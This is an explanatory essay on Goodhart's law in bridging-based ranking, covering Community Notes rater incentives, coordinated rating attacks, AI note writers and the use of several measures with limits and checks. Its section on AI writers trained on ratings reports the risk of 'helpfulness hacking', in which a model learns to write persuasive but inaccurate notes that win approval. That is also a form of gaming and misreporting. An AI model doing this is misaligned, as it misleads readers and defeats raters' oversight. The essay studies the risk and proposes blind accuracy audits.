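Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the errors to depend on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the errors, the average benefit of items that score above a high threshold *m* is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

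where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the errors and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and unrelated errors, this is 0.8*m*. If good posts also tend to get lucky errors (*c* = 0.2), it is 0.73*m*, and if they tend to get unlucky ones (*c* = −0.2), it is 0.94*m*. In each case a higher threshold selects better posts. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, because the goal keeps improving even though the measure gradually stops distinguishing between the best items.

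They also construct a case in which large errors are common and fall mostly on the worst items. Strict selection then drives the goal to its minimum. This resembles the forum, where the score was most wrong about the posts with the least content. Nobody seems to have measured how the errors in real bridging scores are distributed, so we don't know whether those scores behave this way. A platform could find out by randomly assigning users to see the top half, top tenth or top hundredth of posts by score, then comparing how each group's attitudes change.

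Another danger is that recommendations may change what people want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple feed whose user grows used to whatever it shows. The designer tests 100,000 versions of the algorithm and picks the one that scores best, but the test underestimates this effect. Across all versions, the test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the version with the best score produced a satisfaction of 986, when another version would have produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this toy example compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows how testing on fixed data can mislead a designer.

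One defence is to include some items that don't score highest. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform where most users prefer popular content and a minority prefers niche content. Optimising engagement can leave users much worse off, but a platform that starts with a mixture of both and learns from people's choices can come close to the best result for both users and engagement. A bridging feed could similarly reserve places for posts with low or uncertain scores.

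### Shallow content that everyone likes

In most of these models, someone selects among items that don't change. On a real platform, people and software also change what they write and how they rate. The evidence that these changes harm a system built on a bridging measure varies in strength.

| Possible harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Shallow posts crowd out substantial ones | Prediction |
| Raters conform to the majority they expect | Observed change in ratings, with an uncertain cause |
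| Contested subjects get fewer published notes | Observation, partly explained by the rule's demand for agreement |
| A minority of raters blocks helpful notes | Simulation |
| Coordinated raters get poor notes published | Calculation from past ratings |
| AI writers produce persuasive but inaccurate notes | Prediction |

There seems to be no study showing that a platform reduced understanding or trust by optimising a bridging measure.

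Writers who want attention can produce bridging-bait, which is content that both sides like because it says very little. It is written to win diverse approval, as clickbait is written to win clicks. Suppose that each week a forum shows the 50 highest-scoring statements out of 1,000. In the first week, ten of the 50 are platitudes. Once people notice that platitudes score well and write 60 a week, platitudes may fill the whole list, yet the average score of the displayed statements would go up.

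This is a reasonable prediction, given how YouTube's creators responded when the company began to reward watch time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could hardly have detected this effect, because it altered only a few thousand feeds, which gave nobody a reason to write differently. The severity of the problem probably depends on the format. Platitudes are easy to write in an open forum, but a Community Notes writer has to address a particular claim, and raters have little reason to find an empty note helpful. On platforms that also count replies or time spent, bland posts may do poorly on those signals.

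### Raters drawn towards the majority

Community Notes scores its raters as well as its notes. In September 2022 it introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers lose that ability if at least three of their last five notes end with the status "not helpful". These rules discourage careless work, but they also give contributors a reason to guess a note's final status.

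In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such guessing in ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. The algorithm places raters on a line, and the share on the side with fewer raters fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterwards. New arrivals might explain this, so they also followed 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods. Among these people, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note's position matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

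Raters on the smaller side also moved away from controversial subjects, and the share of their ratings that went to notes on those subjects fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The share of posts whose first note later became "helpful" rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on others. X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which helps explain why both shares rose.

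The change in ratings is well documented, but conformity is only one possible explanation. People who rate notes less by political side could also be judging them more on their merits, which a bridging system is supposed to encourage, and the ratings would look the same. The retreat from controversial subjects fits conformity better, although Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of topics descriptive. Bertani and colleagues found that the split between raters began to weaken in March 2022, half a year before Rating Impact, so the rule can't explain the whole trend.

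Their mathematical model shows why conformity would matter. A contributor reports

rating = *ρ* × private opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × expected consensus,

where *ρ* is the weight on the contributor's own opinion, and is lower for more controversial notes. Suppose the majority thinks a note deserves 0.8, the minority thinks it deserves 0.2, and everyone expects a consensus of 0.8. With *ρ* = 0.5, the minority reports 0.5. The midpoint between the two sides then rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the note seems to have bridged the divide although nobody has changed their mind. If contributors report their true opinions, the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness become accurate as the numbers of raters and notes grow. With conformity, the estimates can stay biased however much data X collects.

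As a remedy, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint, rather than by how often they agree with the result. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. But better predictions of ratings don't prove that the right notes get published. A partisan who rejects every note from the other side is very predictable, so X would still need other defences against that kind of rater.

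Bertani and colleagues suggest that the incentive may also have contributed to the rise in negative ratings they observed. A rater can justify "not helpful" by pointing to one obvious flaw, while "helpful" requires checking the note's sources, so negative ratings are an easier way to earn Rating Impact. But the incentive could explain only a small part of the rise, because their data end in September 2022, the month in which Alimohammadi and colleagues say it was introduced. Bertani and colleagues found no sign that notes had become worse since the bridging algorithm replaced the majority rule. Ten independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period, and the later notes averaged 28.8 against 15.5 for the earlier ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

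Publishing a note also changes how people rate it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* compares ratings before and after a note first appears in public. Support rises sharply among raters who usually agree with the note's writer and falls among those who usually disagree. The gap between the two groups is much larger for notes that X later withdraws. The agreement a note wins while few people see it may therefore not last after publication.

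### Biased and coordinated raters

Real ratings don't show which notes deserved to be published, but in a simulation researchers can set the true quality of each note. Truong and colleagues used one to test several kinds of honest bias, as well as sparse ratings. When raters differed widely in how generous they were, more than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished. When notes were strongly polarised, almost 80% of the published notes fell short of the standard for helpfulness. Both errors were less frequent when raters tended to rate notes from the other side, which suggests that X could improve results by encouraging people to do so.

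They then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the algorithm published no truly helpful notes. X's filter removes raters who match the final status of notes less than two-thirds of the time, and it worked well against small numbers of bad raters. Above 12%, the bad raters had enough influence to change the final status, so the filter no longer removed them. If they targeted only one side's notes, they could block all of that side's helpful notes by making up about 20% of raters, while the other side's notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised and preferred to rate their own side's notes, the threshold for blocking nearly all the helpful notes could be as low as 5%.

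These percentages describe a simulated population of 10,750 raters. On X, 5% of all raters would be more than 50,000 accounts, although attackers in a small language community would have far fewer raters to outnumber. The simulation also makes some errors look worse than they are. Without bad raters, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, because most mistakes involved notes close to the threshold. But when 25% of raters were coordinated bad raters, the targeted notes that got through were 55% less helpful.

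Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, studied the opposite danger, that a coordinated group might get a poor note published. They calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push a note on X past the publication threshold, using notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median. For up to 10.7% of these notes, fewer than ten well-chosen ratings would have been enough. This result is a calculation from past data, not a record of attacks, and it covers only the core of the algorithm, without X's surrounding protections.

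Those protections include detecting groups of accounts that rate alike and waiting for more ratings before a provisionally helpful note appears. X also releases its rating data with a 48-hour delay, which makes manipulation harder without preventing outside audits. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, report that they have added further defences in response to their findings. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of published notes from one side, which could reveal a coordinated campaign. For this to work, X would need to identify each note's side without using the algorithm's estimate, because bad raters distort that too.

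### AI writers trained on ratings

Human writers adapt to a score slowly, by noticing what succeeds, but software can be trained on the score directly. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed having language models write notes alongside people, while only people would rate the notes. They also proposed training the models on those ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A separate model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a draft and use those predictions to calculate its likely note intercept. The writing model would then learn to produce drafts with high intercepts.

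This makes approval from diverse raters the explicit target of a powerful optimiser. Li and colleagues warn that a model might become very good at writing persuasive notes that aren't accurate, since raters can't check everything. It might also settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. People might lose interest in writing notes, and the number of notes might overwhelm raters. To counter the blandness, Li and colleagues suggest rewarding models for new styles and lines of research as well as for high predicted scores. To improve accuracy, they suggest having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it, so that raters can see its weaknesses.

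X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. One of the Community Writer's two language models is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. The system uses ratings at almost every step. It predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, writes up to three drafts with each model, selects among the drafts with a classifier trained on past ratings, and deletes notes that begin to do badly.

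X also rewards every AI writer for success on the measure by tying its daily limit to its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. The limit protects raters from having to read many poor notes, but it also gives developers a strong reason to avoid subjects on which the two sides seldom agree, which may be where readers most need a note.

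In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached "helpful" status, while using 22% of all ratings. That is nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Better writing may explain part of the difference, and so may its choice of posts and the early deletion of weak notes. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes from all writers, human and AI, rose by 86%.

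An independent comparison is less favourable to AI writers. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, 13.1% of an AI writer's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which counts against a note. But the average helpfulness scores were almost the same, and the AI writer had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers.

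Speed could be a benefit. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours. The Community Writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. If its notes are accurate, optimising for the score has helped corrections appear early enough to limit reposts.

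The warning about human writers is harder to assess. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that AI adds to what people write, because nobody felt the need for an alternative on those posts. But the figures would be the same if people had stopped writing because an AI had already written a note. Participation was already declining before AI writers arrived. According to Truong and colleagues, the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

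X has since combined the two roles. Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. This gives people more say over the text than rating alone would, and might counteract some of the blandness that Li and colleagues fear.

These success rates can't show whether what Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking" is happening, because they all count notes that raters approved, and the systems are optimised for that approval. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes were written before AI writers existed. Fact-checkers could test for helpfulness hacking by taking random samples of published AI and human notes on similar subjects and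 judging their accuracy without knowing who wrote which. They could repeat this after each round of training to see whether accuracy keeps up with approval.

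## Choosing and running a set of measures

A platform that checks the accuracy of notes as well as their approval has two measures. How much the second measure helps depends on what the two still leave out. The town in the earlier example had 12 units of effort to divide between understanding, trust and room for disagreement. When its organisers measured only understanding, the total value fell to 3.46. If they also measure trust and weight the two equally, they put 6 units into each and nothing into room for disagreement, and the total is √6 + √6 = 4.90. If they measure all three, they keep 4 units on each, and the total is 6.

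The town's total was 6 before anyone measured anything. Setting two targets therefore did some harm, though less than setting one, and using the full set only kept the total at 6. The full set would have raised the total if the town had started from an uneven split.

The third measure can help even if it is a poor one. Suppose the organisers distrust their survey on room for disagreement and give it only a quarter of the weight of the others. They divide the effort into about 5.8, 5.8 and 0.4 units, and the total is 5.43. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, makes the same point about schools. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Adding even rudimentary measures of those subjects can reduce the distortion. The town's numbers exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because the square roots make the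 first fraction of a unit very valuable.

### Measures that share a weakness

Designers can also use several measures of the same thing and average them, in the hope that the errors cancel out. Suppose that each measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal, that all have the same spread, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *k* such measures then has this correlation with the goal:

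0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75 × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*)

| Number of measures | Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Two measures with unrelated errors do better than any number of measures whose errors are correlated at 0.6. A designer who has one text classifier for curiosity may gain little by adding four more trained on labels from the same annotators. If the annotators misread sarcasm, all five scores will probably be wrong about the same posts. A survey of readers would add more than the four extra classifiers, even if it were no more accurate than any of the classifiers.

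Manheim gives the example of a school system that worries about cheating on mathematics and language tests. Testing more subjects doesn't solve the problem, since pupils can cheat on those tests too. The extra tests also take up teaching time.

Even a correlation of 0.79 doesn't make it safe to optimise hard, because large errors may still fill the top of the list.

### Covering the goal with different kinds of evidence

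A set of measures should start from the goal as stated in words and include at least one measure for each part of it. New_Public, a group that studies online public spaces, has done this for a broader goal than bridging. As Goldberg and colleagues describe, its "Civic Signals" divide a flourishing digital public space into four components: it welcomes people, connects them, helps them understand how the public square works, and lets them take meaningful action. A platform could do well at welcoming people but badly at letting them take meaningful action, and a single satisfaction question would probably not reveal the difference.

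Within each part, it helps to combine evidence from different sources. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a workshop about recommender systems, cites the Better Life Index of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The index uses both crime rates and a survey question about whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Crime rates miss unreported crimes, and people may feel less safe after alarming news, so the two measures are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. To measure trust between greens and blues, a designer could similarly combine a survey with a count of how many people accept an invitation to work with an opponent.

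Relying on a single source can mislead, as it did when English hospitals in the 2000s had targets for how long patients waited in emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that official figures showed hospitals seeing 90% of patients in under four hours, but only 69% of patients said so when surveyed. Some hospitals had made patients wait in queues of ambulances. A second official statistic might well have had the same fault, but the hospitals had no control over what patients told a survey.

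Thomas and Uminsky recommend a slate of metrics partly because it is harder to game several at once. They give two business examples. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and integrity. The Japanese company SoftBank measured performance over three time horizons. A bridging team could copy SoftBank by recording reactions to posts the same day, warmth towards opponents after a month and cooperation after a year. A feed that merely amused people would probably do well only on the same-day reactions. Neither company compared its new system with the old one in an experiment, so these examples only illustrate the idea.

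Any set of measures will miss some of what matters. Partnership on AI argues that a company can't know it should measure something new if it doesn't know what is happening to its users. Interviews can provide that knowledge. If several blues tell an interviewer that they have stopped posting because greens correct them so politely and so often, the team has learnt about a problem that would have looked like success in scores for respect and curiosity. It can then look for a way to measure how common the problem is.

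### Targets, limits and checks

A measure can serve as a target, a limit or a check, and much of the value of a portfolio comes from assigning these roles in advance. A target is a measure the team tries to raise. A limit is a measure with a threshold that a change must not cross, however much the change improves the targets. A check is a measure that nobody uses to design the feed or to choose between versions of it, so it can show whether the targets still track the goal.

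A set for a feed used by greens and blues might look like this:

| What it covers | Measure | How it could mislead | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | How close people's guesses about opponents' views are to polling results | People learn the answers to the questions asked | Target |
| Trust | Whether people expect an official from the other party to keep a promise | A scandal changes the answers | Target |
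| Support for violence | Survey questions about partisan violence | People hide their views | Limit |
| Effects on small groups | Bad experiences reported by members of minorities | Those who were treated worst have left | Limit |
| Willingness to cooperate | Acceptance of an invitation to draft a proposal with an opponent | Only enthusiasts reply | Check |
| Room for disagreement | Interviews with people who hold unpopular views | The sample is small | Check |

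Limits are useful because the team doesn't have to decide how much trust would make up for a given amount of violence. But they need careful wording. If the rule is that a feed must not cause a statistically significant increase in support for violence, a small experiment can easily satisfy it, because it would rarely detect an increase. A better rule requires the whole confidence interval to be below the limit. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the interval for the effect of all five rankers on support for violence ran from about −0.015 to 0.055 standard deviations. The rankers would have passed with a limit of 0.06 but not 0.03, even though the estimate was 0.020. Halving the width of that interval would have required about four times as many people.

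A limit can also turn into a target. Manheim describes a rule that caps the hours airline crews may work. Once airlines had to log these hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before. A platform that allowed each user three hostile posts a day might come to treat three as normal. Tracking the average number of hostile posts per user, as well as the number of violations, would show whether this was happening.

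A team can easily spoil a check by using it to choose among designs, which in effect makes it a target. Suppose a team tests 20 feed designs, none of which affects cooperation, and keeps the one with the best cooperation score. If the results are independent, that score will on average be almost 1.9 standard errors too high, so the team needs a new experiment to measure the chosen design's effect.

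Keeping the details of a check secret may help. Manheim compares this to an exam whose questions students don't know in advance. He warns that people gradually work out the questions, so secret measures do best when used once and then changed. Secrecy also makes a system harder to trust. A platform could compromise by announcing that it will test cooperation, changing the task each time, and publishing each task afterwards.

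Outsiders are better placed than the team to run the checks because they don't depend on a good result. They need access to data and to a random sample of users. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, a study of audits that assess AI systems against ethical principles, observes that organisations want metrics partly to demonstrate success. An auditor who lets the company choose the metrics may therefore confirm only what the company does best.

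### When two measures disagree

In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence. Suppose a new ranker does the same. On scales from 0 to 100, it lowers animosity by 3 points and raises support for violence by 0.8. If a point of violence counts *w* times as much as a point of animosity, the net benefit is

3 − 0.8*w*,

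which is positive only if *w* is less than 3 / 0.8 = 3.75. With a weight of 2, the ranker is an improvement of 1.4 points. With a weight of 5, it makes things worse by 1 point.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on the units. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points for animosity scores but only 5 for support for violence, because nearly everyone opposes violence. Measured in standard deviations, animosity falls by 0.12 and support for violence rises by 0.16. With equal weights, the ranker now appears harmful, although the same changes measured in points appeared to be a clear improvement.

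The estimates are uncertain too. If the interval for the increase in violence runs from 0.1 to 1.5 points, the weight at which the ranker stops being worthwhile could be anywhere from 2 to 30. A team that weights violence at 5 would reject the ranker on the central estimate, but it can't be confident in that decision. It could collect more data. It could also decide that doubt about a serious harm is reason enough to wait, and a limit on the upper end of the interval would make that decision automatic.

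Averages also don't show who changed. An average rise of 0.8 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.8, or that 2% of people moved by 40 and the rest didn't change. The second case is probably much more dangerous, since it takes only a few people to commit violence. The team should therefore look at the distribution before applying any weight.

### Who may set the weight

A statistician can work out that 3.75 is the dividing line, but can't determine from the data whether the weight should be above or below it. By default, the platform's staff decide, often without discussing it, when they choose which result counts as success. They understand the system and can act quickly, but they have a commercial interest in the outcome, and the people who may suffer from the violence have no say.

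Letting users adjust their own feeds respects their preferences, and it works well enough for the share of humour or local news. But participants in Partnership on AI's workshop who ran recommender systems reported that only 1% or 2% of users ever adjust a control, so someone still has to choose the default setting. Violence poses a further problem because it harms other people, so a user who gives it zero weight is making a choice on behalf of possible victims.

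Thomas and Uminsky want the people whom a metric will affect most to help develop it from the beginning, alongside experts in the field. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could do this for a bridging measure. The panel would not need to agree on an exact weight. If its members suggested weights between 5 and 50, they would all reject the ranker and could leave their differences over the weight unresolved. If their weights ranged from 1 to 10, they would have to discuss the matter further or vote. The panel could also set a limit, such as allowing support for violence to rise by no more than half a point.

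This gives the decision more legitimacy but doesn't guarantee a good one. A panel of 50 people may include only two from a minority of 4%, and those two could easily be outvoted on how much the minority's safety should count. Whoever convenes the panel has to decide which limits, if any, it can't change.

### Recording and revising the choices

The team should write down its choices before it sees the results, since it would otherwise be easy to find a reason for whichever weight favours the new ranker. A useful record contains:

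- the goal in words, and the part of it that each measure covers
- the role of each measure, with the weights and limits and the reasons for them
- who made each choice and who has to approve a change
- known gaps, such as groups that rarely answer the surveys
- the rule for the decision, for example that a feed must reduce animosity by at least 1 point and that the interval for violence must stay below half a point
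- a date for review, and events that would bring the review forward.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend similar documents from machine learning, such as model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations as well as its scores. Manheim suggests that the team imagine how people could game a metric before adopting it, then revisit the metric at fixed intervals and whenever an agreed warning sign appears, such as a target that keeps improving while a check gets worse.

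When a review leads to a new measure, the team should run the old and new ones together for a while. If trust is 52 on the old survey and 47 on the new one in the same month, later readers can attribute five points of any apparent fall to the change of survey. Frequent revisions make comparisons over time harder, but a measure that can't be revised will eventually stop fitting the goal.

Facebook has revised its targets in response to other measures. *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* draws on Iyer's more than four years of work at the company on its effects on society. Internal studies found that removing some of the rewards for engagement reduced reports of bullying and views of misinformation. The company then stopped optimising for comments and reshares on political content and gave them less weight on all content. An undated internal Facebook plan considered limiting the distribution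 of posts that spread through chains of reshares. It proposed judging separately how this would affect inflammatory content, misinformation, essential content and the platform's growth. Listing these outcomes separately makes conflicts between them visible, but doesn't settle how much growth the company would give up.

### The peacebuilder dialogues

The dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders are the fullest example of using several measures in one process. Konya and colleagues ran them from April to July 2024, during the war that followed the attack of 7 October 2023, with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. The organisers recognised three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, whom a division into two might have marginalised. Each side first held its own dialogue, and then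 about 120 people joined a common one.

Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of one another's. The organisers shortlisted any statement that passed a threshold on either of two bridging measures, max-min agreement or the distance based on the Community Notes model. If each measure passed 80% of the good statements and 10% of the bad ones, with independent errors, accepting either would keep 96% of the good statements and 19% of the bad, while requiring both would keep 64% of the good and 1% of the bad. Accepting either makes sense early in a process, because people can still remove bad statements later but can't recover good ones that were dropped.

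A language model then condensed the shortlist into a few clear statements. Native speakers compared these with the originals, and representatives of all sides reviewed the results. All participants were then asked to vote on all the final statements, and no predicted votes were used. This vote was a check on the algorithms, the language model and the experts. Every statement won the agreement of at least 84% of the voters in each group, and each of the five demands addressed to world leaders won at least 90%.

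The final vote also used more than one measure. Participants ranked the statements as well as agreeing or disagreeing with them, and the organisers gave the three groups equal influence on the result. In an instant runoff, the statement with the fewest first places drops out in each round. The Dowdall score gives a statement 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. These are the results for the five statements addressed to people in the region:

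| Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement in any group | Runoff rank | Dowdall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 | 0.47 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 | 0.49 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 | 0.43 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 | 0.20 |

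Self-determination would come first and the demand about occupation last if the statements were ranked by agreement alone. In the runoff, the demand about occupation comes second and self-determination fourth. Agreement shows what every side can accept, while the rankings show what people think is most important, so a reader who saw only one column would get a misleading idea of the group's priorities.

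Discussion revealed a difference in interpretation that none of these numbers could show. One line that Israeli Jews did not want the other side to cross was justifying the attack of 7 October. When facilitators and representatives from both sides reviewed this, some worried that it would prevent anyone from explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, that explaining it meant analysing its causes, and that only justifying it crossed the line. A high agreement score for the original wording would have hidden this difference.

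Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, and it had no control group. It shows that even during a war, people from all sides could find specific demands they shared, which many had doubted. It doesn't show that using two bridging measures produced better statements than one would have, or that participants came to trust each other more. The participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, so other Israelis and Palestinians might have voted very differently. The organisers withheld the separate results for each side because someone might have used them to stir up division. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking the figures.

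Bridging measures favor bland statements. One suggested remedy is to add a measure of how concrete a statement is. This measure would probably fail in different ways from an agreement score.

### Diverse engagement and quality at Facebook

In an internal 2020 study of comment ranking, Facebook compared a bridging measure with separate measures of quality. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the company found that content that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than content that engaged a homogeneous one. The indicators of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language". Nieman Lab adds that comments with positive engagement from diverse audiences were much less likely to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

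These results are encouraging because the measures use different evidence. Engagement from both sides depends on who reacts, language scores depend on the words, and reports depend on whether readers object. If all three point to the same comments, a fault in one measure is less likely to explain the result. But all three could still miss the same problem. A comment such as "Puppies are nice" would attract people from both parties, contain respectful words and generate no reports. The study also assessed the quality of comments, not whether people who read them came to understand or trust their opponents. And if a platform ranked comments by diverse engagement for years, the relationship between engagement and quality might weaken, so the platform would need to keep measuring quality separately.

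### Pairing bridging with balancing

A feed that ranks only by diverse approval leaves out views that one side holds strongly and the other rejects, even if they are central to a public debate. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that feeds combine bridging (finding consensus across a community's divisions) with balancing (representing those divisions fairly). The paper traces the idea to the Hutchins Commission, whose 1947 report on the American press distinguished news, on which a diverse society could agree, from opinion, which editors should present in a balanced way.

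In a town of 300 greens and 200 blues, a feed with ten places could give five to posts that both sides value and divide the other five in proportion to the population, with three for posts that matter most to greens and two for posts that matter most to blues. The proposal to close the high street to cars, which 98% of greens and 45% of blues support, could then appear as a green view. Weyl and colleagues would also label each post with the communities it bridges or represents, so a blue reader would know that the proposal is popular among greens and would not mistake it for a general consensus.

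Balancing partly offsets bridging's tendency to favor bland content and neglect contested subjects. However, the post that greens value most might insult blues, so the feed would still need a limit on hostile content. A fair share is also hard to define. If shares followed population, a minority of 40 people in a population of 1,000 would get one balanced place in 25, or one post every five visits if each visit had five balanced places. If every group had an equal share, the same 40 people would get as much space as groups 12 times their size.

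Weyl and colleagues also propose an unusual way to set the weights, in which individuals and communities could pay subscriptions to increase the weight of the content they value, with support for those who are underserved. This would give platforms a source of income that doesn't depend on engagement alone. It would also give wealthy communities more influence unless the support were generous, and it might give too little weight to the benefits of bridging for people who don't pay. The proposal's effects on readers have not yet been tested.

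### Composites, selective reporting and responsibility

For ranking, a portfolio only delays the problem, because a feed has to put its posts in one order and so must combine the measures into one number. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which subtracts hostile scores from constructive ones, gives the same score of 0.3 to a constructive but angry post (bridging average 0.6, negative average 0.3) and a bland post that says little (0.3 and 0).

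But people don't need a composite to decide whether to adopt, change or withdraw the ranker. They can look at several results side by side, and if they set a limit on one measure, gains on others can't make up for breaching it. Even a composite does better than one of its parts if the parts together cover more of the goal and fail in different ways. The objection does show that adding measures can't remove the need for value judgements, but most of the practical case for using several still holds.

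A more troubling objection is that people can more easily choose the result they like when there are many measures than when there is one. A company could advertise the one measure that improved by chance and ignore the rest. Manheim observes that managers who can apply metrics selectively may use them to disguise decisions they made for other reasons.

Preregistration removes much of this freedom. The registered report is a strict version, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers carry it out. Nature (2026) published the reviews of one such study, which set out to test how engagement-based algorithms affect the content people see, the kinds of political dialogue they regard as normal, and their animosity towards the other party. Reviewers commented on the plan and later on the finished study, so the researchers could not have quietly dropped an outcome. A platform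 could arrange something similar with an outside auditor for its most important experiments, though hardly for the hundreds of small tests it might run in a year.

Using several measures can also confuse people. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) warns that several metrics for the same risk may conflict, and that non-experts find them hard to interpret. If one team is responsible for trust, another for accuracy and a third for limits on violence, each may blame the others when relations between greens and blues get worse. The remedy is to make one named person or body responsible for the overall decision, and to keep the set small. Each new measure costs money and gives people another thing to game, so it should cover a part of the goal that the others miss or fail in a clearly different way. Five measures chosen this way would be better than thirty chosen because the team already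 had them.

### The case for one headline number

Some people, with good reason, would prefer a single measure of bridging, similar to GDP. Journalists could report it, voters could remember it, and a regulator could ask why it had fallen. Few people would read a table of six measures with confidence intervals. A company would also find it harder to explain away a fall in one well-known number than a mixed set of results.

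The history of GDP supports both using a single measure and using several. Partnership on AI notes that critics have called GDP a narrow and short-sighted goal since its introduction in 1934, and that governments increasingly use multidimensional measures of well-being. Yet GDP remains in use, probably in part because it is simple. Economists can also use prices to add up bread and haircuts, but no comparable prices exist for combining trust and accurate beliefs.

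A single average can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose greens' trust in their opponents falls from 60 to 58 and blues' trust falls from 40 to 38. If greens' share of the platform's users grows from 50% to 70% over the same period, average trust rises from 50 to 52, although trust fell by two points in both groups. This is Simpson's paradox, which Manheim gives as a reason to keep measures separate. A publisher who noticed the problem could avoid it by holding the groups' shares constant, as price indices do with a basket of goods.

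A headline number does the least harm when it serves as a public summary and no feed is designed to raise it. An independent body could calculate it from surveys of a random sample of the population, including people who have left the platform, and publish it with its components and their weights. Most readers would probably still look only at the headline number, as governments did with the Human Development Index. The body could therefore withhold that number whenever a component crossed its limit, so that an improvement in warmth could not mask a large rise in support for violence.
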